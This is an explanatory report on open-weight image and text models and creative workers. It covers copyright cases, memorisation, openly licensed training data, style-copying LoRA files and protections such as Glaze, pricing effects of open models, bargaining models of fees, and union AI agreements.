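The claim that these models can produce only one look is too strong. Heer recognised the insect pictures that Paul Freeman made at the library as the work of the same mind that made the older photocopier collages. The essay's economic argument, that many people's work goes into a model while the owner keeps the profit, is harder to answer. Open weights weaken that objection a little because anyone can use them, but releasing them doesn't pay the people who supplied the work.

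### Can a downloaded model itself infringe copyright?

Whether a model uses other people's work without permission matters more for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer distributes copies of the weights. If the weights are an illegal copy of someone's pictures, every download is another illegal copy.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It then relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible and that making weights available to people who download them in the UK counts as importing them, according to *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. But she found that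 Stable Diffusion stores none of Getty's pictures, and described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

Getty has permission to appeal. The Copyright Act treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argues that nobody could have made the model without copying Getty's pictures, so the model is an infringing copy even if it contains none of them. Popple and Acton (2026), two lawyers who analysed the appeal, think the Act's wording could support either side. They point out that only the downloadable version enters the UK, while the web version stays on servers abroad. A win for Getty could therefore make publishing a model's weights riskier than selling access to the same model.

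A Getty victory could also affect freelancers. The same part of the Act covers people who import an infringing copy for more than private use, or possess one in the course of a business, if they know or have reason to believe it is infringing. A UK illustrator who uses Stable Diffusion for commissions might then fall under that rule. Getty put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Popple and Acton expected a decision around the turn of the year.

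The appeal won't settle whether models store copies, because Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion doesn't. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that holding the lyrics in the weights was itself copying. Popple and Acton also note this difference between the two cases.

### How much of a picture stays in the weights

A rough average is easy to work out:

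bytes per picture = size of the weights ÷ number of training pictures

The image generator in the first Stable Diffusion had about 860 million weights, or 1.7 GB at 16 bits each, and was trained on pictures from a collection of roughly 2.3 billion. That is less than one byte per picture in the collection, compared with about 300,000 bytes for a small web picture. Doctorow (2024), in *AI "Art" and Uncanniness*, uses a similar figure for Midjourney to argue that training doesn't infringe copyright. He argues that the developer makes temporary copies, as a search engine does, measures them, as a scholar might count the words in Agatha Christie's novels, and publishes the measurements as software.

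The average doesn't hold for pictures that appear many times in the data, which Doctorow accepts a model can memorise, as Stable Diffusion did with Getty's watermark. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and found about a hundred near-copies. Text models can retain much more. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. They counted a short passage as memorised if the model would continue it word for word at least half the time.

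Doctorow suggests that developers compare a finished model with its training data and delete anything it has memorised. A company that hosts its model can do this at any time. The developer of an open-weight model has to do it before release, because they can't repair the copies on people's computers.

### The American cases

American courts have not decided whether Stable Diffusion infringes copyright. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and added Runway to the case later that year. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick dismissed some claims and let others continue (Sookman, 2024). One surviving claim is that Stability encouraged infringement by distributing the model. The artists relied partly on a statement by the company's former chief executive that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte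 file.

Judge Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether he can decide the case without a trial, and he has not set a trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Getty's separate American case against Stability is set for trial on 18 January 2028, according to *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits. An illustrator choosing a model today has no final American ruling to go by.

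Court cases over text models are slightly further along. In June 2025 another judge held that Meta's training of Llama on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He ruled this way because the authors had offered weak evidence of harm to their sales, and he wrote that such training would often be illegal. Thirteen bestselling authors have since asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A claim about Meta's use of file-sharing to get the books is still open, with a hearing on 25 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026)). Doctorow's statement that it is "unequivocally wrong" to call training infringement therefore goes further than the rulings so far.

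### What this means for someone selling the pictures

Neither Getty nor Andersen is suing illustrators who use Stable Diffusion. A freelancer's more immediate risk is producing a picture that closely resembles somebody else's. In the US, a person can be liable for copying a protected work even without meaning to. Copyright covers characters and particular pictures but not a general style, so a loose watercolour landscape is much safer than a mouse in red shorts that looks like Mickey Mouse.

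The developer may face less legal risk from such a picture than the person who made it. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement. Midjourney now cites that ruling in its defense against Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, which argue that it doesn't protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If the courts accept Midjourney's reading, developers of open-weight models could benefit even more, because they don't make users' pictures themselves.

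Some paid services, including OpenAI's for business customers, promise to cover certain copyright claims, but a model under the Apache 2.0 licence comes without any warranty. A freelancer who has promised a client that the work is original can reduce the risk by starting from their own sketch, leaving artists' names out of the prompt, and checking the result with a reverse image search before delivery.

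Selling an AI-generated picture also doesn't mean owning its copyright. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated work, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position in March 2026. Anyone can therefore copy and sell such a picture, which Doctorow sees as a real obstacle for companies that want to replace artists.

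Local tools can strengthen a user's copyright claim, because the user makes more of the decisions. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made by repainting one area after another. Its creator is the head of Invoke, a company that makes software for running open models. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the parts. Saving intermediate versions can help an illustrator who wants similar protection.

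### Models trained on work that people had agreed to share

CommonCanvas was the first serious attempt to match Stable Diffusion without scraped pictures. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues collected about 70 million photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on stated conditions. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on over 30 times as many pictures. In their test with human judges, the largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2.

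Training such a model costs less than many people assume. MosaicML, whose researchers worked on CommonCanvas, had already trained a model with Stable Diffusion 2's design for under $50,000. In 2025, the stock-picture company Freepik and its partner Fal trained F Lite on about 80 million pictures that Freepik had the right to use. They used 64 data-centre chips for about two months, or roughly 92,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $184,000, not counting the pictures.

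Spawning previewed its image model Public Diffusion in a private test in late 2024, so most artists could not download it. Sample images from a preview are a poor guide to how well a model follows other people's prompts. The company has also published 12.4 million captioned public-domain pictures that anyone can train on, less than a fifth as many as CommonCanvas used.

For text, the main example is Comma, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners released in June 2025. They trained it on the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents and computer code. The larger training run covered 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta used 184,320 chip-hours to train a Llama 2 model of the same size on the same amount of text, so the computing for Comma probably cost a few hundred thousand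 dollars.

| Model | Trained on | Memory for the weights | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCanvas, largest version | About 70 million Creative Commons photographs | About 5 GB at 16 bits | Close to Stable Diffusion 2, from 2022 |
| F Lite | About 80 million stock pictures | 10 GB at 8 bits | Its makers warned of malformed figures and poor lettering |
| Comma, 7 billion parameters | Up to 2 trillion word-pieces of open text | 3.5 GB at 4 bits | Close to Llama 2, from 2023 |
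| Stable Audio Open | About 486,000 Creative Commons recordings | About 2 GB at 16 bits | Good for sound effects, poor for songs |

All four models fit on a home computer, although F Lite's text encoder also needs graphics memory unless it and the image model are loaded one at a time. Quality is the larger problem. An illustrator would immediately notice that CommonCanvas's images are worse than FLUX 3 Image Klein's. Comma is a raw text predictor, so it follows instructions poorly, and its training text contains little recent fiction because most of that is under copyright. A historical novelist might find the old books it was trained on useful, but for most writers it can't replace a current Qwen model. Stable Audio Open is the easiest to recommend, because a film-maker who needs the sound of rain or a slamming door gives up little by using it.

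An open licence doesn't always mean that someone agreed to AI training. Most of the CommonCanvas photographs came from a Flickr collection published in 2014, years before image generators existed. Their owners agreed to reuse, but few can have expected it to include AI training. The photographs also lacked usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues had them written by another model, which was trained partly on scraped web pictures. Spawning's public-domain collection has machine-written captions too.

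Paid-for data raises similar doubts. Adobe trained Firefly, its proprietary image generator, largely on its stock library, and some contributors complained that they had never expressly agreed to this. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated, some by Midjourney. The Israeli company Bria trains its models on pictures licensed from agencies including Getty. It publishes the models' weights but charges for commercial use.

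These models address the objection that developers took work without permission, but they don't help an illustrator who loses a job to a picture made with one. Some of the protesters in Calgary were worried about that too.

### Why your own drawings don't change the base model

When an illustrator trains a LoRA style file on 40 of their own drawings, the resulting pictures still depend on the original model, because LoRA leaves its weights unchanged. With FLUX 3 Image Klein, the drawings determine an estimated 44 million numbers in the add-on file, while the model's 5.6 billion weights stay as Black Forest Labs trained them. If the illustrator asks for a motorbike in ink and watercolour, the style file supplies the ink line, but nearly all the information about motorbikes comes from the original weights.

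Forty drawings contain far too few subjects to train a general model from scratch. Training from scratch on a small set of pictures can work for a narrow task, though. The pix2pix design behind Roman Lipski's Muse can learn from a few hundred pictures because it only has to turn one kind of image into another. Such a tool can produce variations on Lipski's paintings but can't draw a motorbike on request.

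The practical way for most illustrators to address both concerns is to train a style file on top of CommonCanvas or F Lite. They would keep their own line and palette, but figures and objects would be weaker than with FLUX.

### Files that copy living artists

The same method works on someone else's drawings. In 2022 a student in Canada trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and posted it online. Andy Baio reported on his blog, Waxy, that the training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Mengert had not known about it, and she told Baio that she couldn't have given permission for many of the pictures because she had drawn them for clients such as Disney.

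Removing an artist from a base model gives limited protection. The name of the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski was among the most popular words in early Stable Diffusion prompts. It had much less effect in version 2, so in 2023 a volunteer trained a LoRA file to bring his style back.

Hosting sites act mainly on complaints. Civitai, the largest site for LoRA files, has a report form for artists who believe that a model uses their art. American hosts generally remove material after a valid copyright notice, but a LoRA file contains no pictures and copyright doesn't protect style, so an artist may struggle to show what the file copies. Files removed from one site can also reappear on another. After Civitai removed files that imitate real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

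Some artists try to protect pictures before posting them. Glaze, a free program from Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago, makes slight changes that mislead a model during fine-tuning. It redraws the picture in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and then looks for a change to the original that solves this problem:

make encoder(drawing + change) as close as possible to encoder(redrawn picture), with the change too faint to bother a viewer

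Glaze alters a drawing slightly so that an image model's encoder, the half of its autoencoder that compresses images, turns it into numbers that suggest a different style. A person sees almost the original drawing, but a LoRA file trained on those numbers learns the wrong style. In its developers' 2023 tests, Glaze disrupted more than 92 per cent of attempts at imitation. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to make whole models confuse one subject with another.

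The protection that tools such as Glaze and Nightshade give pictures doesn't last. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues in Zurich and at Google DeepMind showed that simple steps, such as adding noise to a protected picture and then enlarging it with another model, removed most of the effect. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes 99.98 per cent of the time and could remove them. Someone who has saved a protected picture can wait for a better removal tool, and the artist can't strengthen that copy. Glaze is still worth using against casual imitators, but posting small versions of pictures and keeping full-size files for clients may do as much.

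### Tools that a community makes for itself

The writer and technologist Anil Dash proposes a different way to deal with consent in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (2026). Dash argues that millions of people use the big companies' AI even though they dislike it and feel guilt or shame about using it. Dash wants creators to build small tools for their own communities, and those communities would hold them accountable for how the tools work. Dash imagines "a lot of different little AIs from little responsible players" rather than a single rival to ChatGPT.

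Dash suspects that many such tools already exist but are little known because nobody spends billions promoting them. He doesn't test that suspicion or explain how a community would pay for one. The speech models that the Māori broadcaster builds in New Zealand are a close match, because its licence keeps the recordings with the people who made them.

A group of illustrators could do something similar at modest cost. If 200 members each contributed 50 drawings, they would have 10,000, enough to train a strong shared style file but far too few for a general image model. They could use the file with CommonCanvas, vote on who may use it, and remove a member's drawings by retraining the file without them. If they used FLUX instead, the pictures would look better, but they would again rely on the work of outsiders whom nobody had asked.

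## Would small open models strengthen creative workers' bargaining position?

Creative workers bargain with AI firms over the price of tools, and with clients, publishers and studios over pay. Open models help with the price of tools, but the sums are small. Their effect on pay is larger and can help or hurt workers, because clients can download the same models.

### How a free model limits the price of a paid one

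A customer keeps paying for a service only while it beats the free alternative. That sets a limit:

highest price = value of the paid service − value of the open model + cost of running the open model

Suppose an illustrator gets $60 of value a month from a paid image service and $45 from a local model. A 16 GB graphics card at $850 comes to about $24 a month over three years, so the service can charge up to 60 − 45 + 24 = $39 a month before the illustrator switches. At the card's launch price of $429, the limit was $27, so the memory shortage has raised the most that paid services can charge. An illustrator who already owns a gaming PC would switch at any price above $15.

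Small open models can hold down the price of a proprietary system even if nobody switches, because the company knows that its customers could. But if most customers own thin laptops that can't run these models well, the company may earn more by charging a higher price, such as $39, and losing the few who own gaming PCs.

Writers can benefit without buying a graphics card, because rival hosts offer the same open text models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that 16 competing companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Amazon and Google also sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but at the same price as Anthropic.

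Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably also restrain the prices of proprietary ones. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) states this more firmly, calling open models a "competitive floor that disciplines pricing". The data can't show how strong the effect is, because there is no market without open models to compare with.

### Why customers kept paying for proprietary models

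Proprietary models still had most of the market in 2025, although price and test scores alone would have favoured open models. Nagle and Yue studied daily use from May to September of that year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Proprietary models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens (pieces of words) and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue, even though open models were 87 per cent cheaper, at an average of $0.23 per million tokens compared with $1.86.

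Differences in quality explain only part of this. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models in use scored about 90 per cent as high as the proprietary ones. The average time open models took to match the best proprietary score also fell, from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

Some customers paid more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science questions, by 75 per cent to 67, and on programming, by 52 to 46. Qwen3-235B cost about a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that average prices would fall by about 70 per cent if every such customer switched to a better and cheaper open model.

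They list ten possible explanations and can't tell which matter most. Several would be good reasons to pay more:

- The tests may miss qualities that customers care about, such as style and reliability.
- A firm may have spent months fitting its prompts to one model.
- A large provider offers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.

Some customers may also choose proprietary models because they haven't heard of the newer open ones, and some managers choose a famous name because nobody will blame them for it. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that companies also wrongly believe an open model will make their private data public.

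The gap in the tests is an especially plausible reason in creative work. A science score doesn't measure how well a model writes dialogue, so a novelist can reasonably pay more for Claude because its characters sound better. The study also leaves out chat subscriptions, image and video services, fine-tuned models and everything people run at home, and OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the market the study does cover.

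### The move to open models in 2026

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenRouter's data up to November 2025, described an open-model share of roughly 30 per cent as the market's "equilibrium". But open-weight models' share of word-pieces then rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The share also rose on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, reaching 56 per cent in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

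Spending moved much less, and nearly three quarters of it on OpenRouter still goes to proprietary models. Based on the shares of word-pieces and spending, customers now seem to pay roughly eight to ten times as much per word-piece for a proprietary model, up from about six times in mid-2025. These figures are rough because customers use the two kinds of model for different jobs and get some open models free, but they show no sign that the owners of proprietary models have cut their prices to match open ones.

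The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84 per cent between January and November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the fall to a change in what people buy, not to an equal cut in every model's list price. Customers who moved to cheaper open-weight models account for 28 per cent of the fall. Another 33 per cent comes from reusing text that a model has already read, which providers charge less for.

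Most of this traffic comes from software agents that repeatedly read the same files, so it has little to do with how a writer would use a model. OpenRouter estimates that accounts with human-like usage paid $0.41 per million word-pieces in November, half as much as in January. At that price, their average request of about 3,500 word-pieces cost about a seventh of a cent. A writer who sent a hundred such requests a day would pay a little over $4 a month.

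The popular open models are also mostly too big for a home computer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, has 550 billion parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which does fit, handled 0.5 trillion word-pieces in its first few days, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 78 trillion that week. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, points out that OpenRouter doesn't count models that people run on their own machines. Small models may therefore be more popular than these rankings suggest.

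An illustrator with one cheap AI plan spends $120 to $240 a year on it, so switching to a free tool would save at most $240. Earning $100 less on each of three commissions would cost the illustrator $300. The effect of open models on pay therefore matters more than the savings on subscriptions.

### How a model changes a fee

Economists often describe a deal between two parties with this formula:

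pay = a + β(V − a − b)

V is what the finished work is worth to the client. The outside options, a and b, are what the worker and the client would each get without a deal. The deal creates a gain of V − a − b, and β is the worker's share of it. The mathematician John Nash derived a version with an equal split in 1950. In practice β depends on things such as who can wait longer and who knows more about the going rate.

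Suppose a book cover is worth $1,000 to a publisher, the illustrator could earn $300 elsewhere in the same time, and the publisher has no other way to get a cover. The gain from making a deal is $700. If they split it equally, the illustrator gets $300 + $350 = $650.

Now suppose the publisher can use an image model to make a cover worth $600 after costs. The gain from hiring the illustrator shrinks to $100 and the fee falls to $350, even though the illustrator's cover is still worth $1,000.

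| Situation | V | a | b | Pay | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $1,000 | $300 | $0 | $650 | $350 |
| Client can make a cover alone | $1,000 | $300 | $600 | $350 | $650 |
| Illustrator also has a model that improves the cover | $1,400 | $300 | $600 | $550 | $850 |
| Client gets that model too | $1,400 | $300 | $1,000 | $350 | $1,050 |
| Only the illustrator has it, and it also brings in better work elsewhere | $1,400 | $500 | $600 | $650 | $750 |

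With an equal split, the fee rises by 50 cents for every dollar that a model adds to V and falls by 50 cents for every dollar that it adds to b, so it doesn't change if the model adds the same amount to both. Anyone can download an open model, so a worker who simply uses one well should not expect a higher fee without adding something that the client can't get from the same model.

b can rise even if the publisher never learns ComfyUI. A less experienced illustrator with the same open model might offer a cover worth $800 for $200, which also leaves the publisher with $600. Easy-to-use models therefore increase competition between workers as well as from software.

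If b rises above $700 in the first example, there is no gain left to share and the publisher makes the cover itself. The lost commission is not counted in the average fee for the remaining work, so a study that looks only at completed commissions can understate the damage.

Open models can also improve a worker's own outside option. A film-maker who can make a short film alone, or a novelist who can produce an audiobook without a publisher, has something to fall back on when a client offers too little. The last row of the table shows that the fee returns to $650 if this option is worth $200. But a self-published work still has to find an audience, and open models also make everyone else's work cheaper to produce.

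The formula doesn't give the size of these effects. The value of b may already be close to V for a generic blog illustration, but it may be close to zero for a cover by an artist whose name sells books. Measuring what has happened to commissions requires data on real jobs.

### Raffel's case for a personal model

Raffel doubts that local models alone would save jobs. A company that can give work cheaply to an AI system has no obvious reason to keep an employee just because the employee's model runs on a laptop. Raffel proposes that each person have a model that assists them, reproduces their voice and reflects their tastes. Employers could get the model only by working with its owner, which would make the owner more valuable. Raffel's post is dated June 2025 but discusses models from April 2026.

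In the table's terms, a personal model should raise V and leave b unchanged. The fee then rises from $350 to $550, as in the third row. This holds only if nobody else can get the same model or make a close copy.

Raffel says that users would need protection against theft. Theft is the easier problem for an illustrator. A style file with 44 million numbers is easy to copy because it takes up only about 88 MB at 16 bits per number. But an illustrator who runs it at home and delivers finished pictures never has to hand it over.

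Imitation is harder to prevent because it requires only published work, as the copies of Hollie Mengert's drawing style and of 30 authors' writing styles in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study showed. A personal model trained only on published work therefore gives its owner little that a determined client couldn't reproduce. Anything exclusive has to come from material nobody else has, such as rejected sketches, notes for a series of novels or unreleased recordings, or from the owner's judgement about which result to keep.

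Personal models also have to work well enough to be worth paying for. The small models trained on individual writers' texts by Chakravorty and by Jung and An gave modest results. Raffel thinks better methods would help, particularly training on a person's preferences as well as their writing. Workshop Labs, a company with roughly this goal, now belongs to the AI company Thinking Machines, and Raffel isn't sure whether the work has continued.

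### Artists who sold access to a model

Several artists have already offered models of their style or voice, though on different terms from those Raffel has in mind. Tess.design, which the video-editing company Kapwing launched in 2024, sold pictures from models that each imitated one consenting artist, who got half of the revenue.

An equal split pays the artist little because the fee for a generated picture is tiny. If a customer pays 10 cents for a picture and the artist gets 5 cents, the artist needs to sell 13,000 pictures to replace one $650 commission. The artist also competes with their own model, because customers can get the style without hiring the artist, which raises b.

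The musician Holly Herndon chose a different arrangement for Holly+, a model of her voice that went online in 2021. Anyone could upload a recording and get back a version sung in Herndon's voice. A group of supporters voted on which of the resulting works to sell as official. Half of the profit from a sale went to the person who made the work, 40 per cent to the group and 10 per cent to Herndon.

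Herndon gave away the voice but kept control of the approval, which only Herndon and the supporters could give. This is sensible when copies cost almost nothing to make, and it suits a musician whose name already attracts listeners. A session singer could offer the same approval, but few buyers would pay for it. In 2023 the musician Grimes similarly offered to split the royalties on any successful song that used an AI copy of Grimes's voice.

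These schemes tested whether people would pay for access to a style or a voice. They didn't test Raffel's idea of keeping the model private so that clients have to hire the person. A closer test would compare the fees of similar illustrators with and without private models.

### Contracts that take the model away

A personal model helps a worker only if the worker can keep it. Employees are in the weakest position, because American law normally treats what they make at work as their employer's property. An animation studio could train a model on ten years of a designer's drawings and keep using it after the designer left.

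Something similar has happened to office workers. After Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, the trustees selling its assets announced in August 2026 that they had sold the staff's emails, memos and calendars to Google for AI training. The staff had written the messages, but the airline owned the copyright. Doctorow describes the sale in *IP can't save you from AI*, a post on his blog, Pluralistic.

Freelancers usually own their work until they sign it away, and standard contracts include broad transfers of rights. Pluralistic's 2024 post *Harpercollins wants authors to sign away AI training rights* quotes publishers' language that claims rights in media "yet to be devised throughout the universe". Its author, Cory Doctorow, also saw one of the five largest publishers refuse to promise that it wouldn't train AI on a book. The creator fought for that promise, and the publisher held up the book until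 it was clear that the terms were final.

A client could ask an illustrator for the style file along with the pictures. Handing it over moves the next job from the third row of the table to the fourth, and the fee falls from $550 to $350. An illustrator who expects ten more jobs from the client would lose 10 × $200 = $2,000, so the file should cost at least that much. It is safer to sell only the pictures and have the contract bar the client from training a model on them.

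Performers have some legal protection. A California law that took effect in 2025 makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if it would let a company use the replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses specifically enough, and the performer had no lawyer or union in the negotiation. The law covers voices and likenesses, so it doesn't help an illustrator or novelist whose style a client wants to copy.

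### Doctorow on rights without leverage

Cory Doctorow likes local models but doesn't expect them to protect anyone's wages. In *AI and amateurism*, a June 2026 post on Pluralistic, he writes that "long after the AI bubble pops, there will be local models", which people will use to make odd, personal software for themselves. In *Cory Doctorow*, a Red Pepper interview, he told Lacy that the bubble's collapse would also put cheap graphics chips on the market and free skilled workers to improve open models.

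People could certainly keep using downloaded models after an AI crash. It is less certain that they could buy cheap hardware to run them at home, because many data-centre chips come on boards that don't fit an ordinary PC. No crash has happened so far. Spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between January and November, although that doesn't show whether AI firms will earn back their investment.

Many artists want copyright law to require permission for AI training, so that they can refuse or charge for it. Doctorow replies that a right helps in pay negotiations only if its owner can walk away, and authors facing five large publishers or musicians facing three large record labels mostly can't. Congress has repeatedly expanded copyright since 1976, but he writes that these rights "did not give us leverage," and that media companies became richer while the people who make the work became poorer.

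In their 2022 book *Chokepoint Capitalism*, Cory Doctorow and the law professor Rebecca Giblin compared giving creative workers more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which only makes the bullies richer. Doctorow concludes that the lawsuits of studios and publishers against AI firms will determine which company gets the money that workers lose. The studios suing over training also want to use AI to employ fewer writers.

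Doctorow's argument holds to the extent that β in the bargaining formula is close to zero for most creative workers. Suppose a new training right lets a publisher sell a book to an AI firm for an extra $200, so V rises by $200. With an equal split, the author's pay rises by $100. If the publisher can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, β is zero and the author gets nothing extra.

HarperCollins's 2024 offer to its authors is mixed evidence. The publisher asked them to let an AI company train on their books for a fixed fee, split equally between author and publisher, with each reportedly getting $2,500 a title. Authors could not negotiate the fee, which is consistent with Doctorow's argument, but they could refuse and still have their books published. Doctorow expects publishers to make permission a condition of publication next. If they do, the right to refuse will give authors very little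 protection.

His historical argument is weaker. Copyright protection expanded while many authors' and musicians' incomes fell, but online piracy, streaming and the mergers he criticizes happened in the same decades. Incomes might have fallen further without the extra protection.

### The reply from those who favour licensing

Supporters of licensing can point out that most creative workers have no union. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors, including most illustrators and novelists. Freelancers who agree on minimum fees among themselves can also break competition law. Doctorow wants Congress to repeal the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act, which banned industry-wide bargaining, but accepts that this would be harder than expanding copyright. In the short term, copyright may be the only source of bargaining power freelancers have.

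Europe gives self-employed workers more freedom to bargain collectively. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022, some self-employed people who work alone can do so without breaking EU competition law.

Copyright can also be a basis for collective bargaining. Songwriters have bargained this way for more than a century through collecting societies, which license the work of thousands of them together and share out the money. This gives them more leverage with AI developers than they would have alone, because a developer cannot easily do without most of a country's popular music. The Swedish society STIM introduced a licence for AI training in 2025, and the German society GEMA brought the case over song lyrics that OpenAI lost in Munich.

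Lawmakers can also write the split into the law. When an American online radio station plays a recording, half of the royalty goes to the record company and half goes separately to the performers, so the record company can't simply take the performers' share through a contract. A right designed like this answers much of Doctorow's objection and is close to what he prefers, which is rules that change who gets paid.

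Supporters of licensing can also cite Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors. But the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use. The remaining claim was that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies, so the settlement doesn't show what an ordinary training licence would cost.

A licence requirement could also weaken creative workers' position over the price of tools. Licensing 100,000 books at $3,000 each would cost $300 million, roughly a thousand times the estimated computing bill for the openly licensed text model Comma. A large firm could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of customers, but a non-profit that gives its model away could not. If licences cost that much, there would be fewer free models to hold down the price of paid ones. A cheaper collective licence, or an exemption for non-profit developers,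 would reduce the problem.

### What the Hollywood unions agreed

Doctorow's main example of leverage is Hollywood, where writers and actors bargain with all the large studios together. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118. The writers' 2023 agreement set these rules on AI:

- A studio can't treat AI output as "literary material", so a script that began with a chatbot doesn't reduce a writer's credit or pay.
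- A studio has to tell a writer when it hands over AI-generated material.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI.
- A writer may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

A screenwriter needs the studio's consent to use AI on a studio job, even if the model runs locally and was trained on the screenwriter's own scripts.

These rules can protect jobs that a minimum fee alone would not. Suppose a union sets a minimum of $650 for the job in the table, and the client can make something worth $600 without the worker. Hiring the worker would leave the client with only $350, so the client would not hire. The minimum protects the job only if the agreement also lowers b by making it harder for the client to go ahead without a person. The writers' rules partly do this, because a studio that starts from an AI draft and then hires a writer saves little.

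The actors' 2023 agreement requires a studio to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them, and to pay for the days of work the replica saves. The 2023 terms were weaker for invented AI performers that copy no particular actor, and mainly required the studio to notify the union and bargain.

Both unions have since ratified new contracts, each for four years instead of the usual three. The writers approved theirs on 24 April 2026 and the actors theirs on 4 June, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Union leaders say the actors' contract protects members against synthetic actors. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of votes were in favour, and quotes the union's president, Sean Astin, as saying that the contract "builds on the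 gains" of 2023. Only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted.

The studios wanted the fourth year for stability, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only after they made it worthwhile. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members also ratified new agreements for television animation in October. Voice actors in animation have particular reason to care about AI terms, because people can now clone voices on home computers.

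Doctorow overstates the result when he writes that the screenwriters "comprehensively" beat AI in their workplace. The 2023 agreement still lets a studio produce an AI draft and pay a writer to rework it. It also didn't settle whether studios may train models on old scripts. The Writers Guild only kept its right to object.

The contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An advertising agency that makes its commercials with MiniMax H3 has no obligations to the actors' union unless it has signed one of the union's agreements, and a publisher that replaces a cover artist with AI breaks no union rule. Four years is also a long time in this field, since Stable Diffusion came out less than four years before the actors ratified their deal.

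## What has happened to commissions and pay since image and text models spread?

Many creative workers say they have lost work to AI, and records from freelance platforms show that demand for some writing, translation and image work fell after 2022. The evidence on pay is mixed, and American wage statistics up to 2024 show almost no effect on artists. Very few studies can separate the effects of open models from those of proprietary ones. The best exception is a study of a case in China, where hackers turned a paid image model into a free download.

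### What illustrators and other workers report

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46 per cent of 549 British illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. More than half said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22 per cent of those had lost over half of it, according to 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Clients had pressed 31 per cent to accept lower fees and 27 per cent to work faster.

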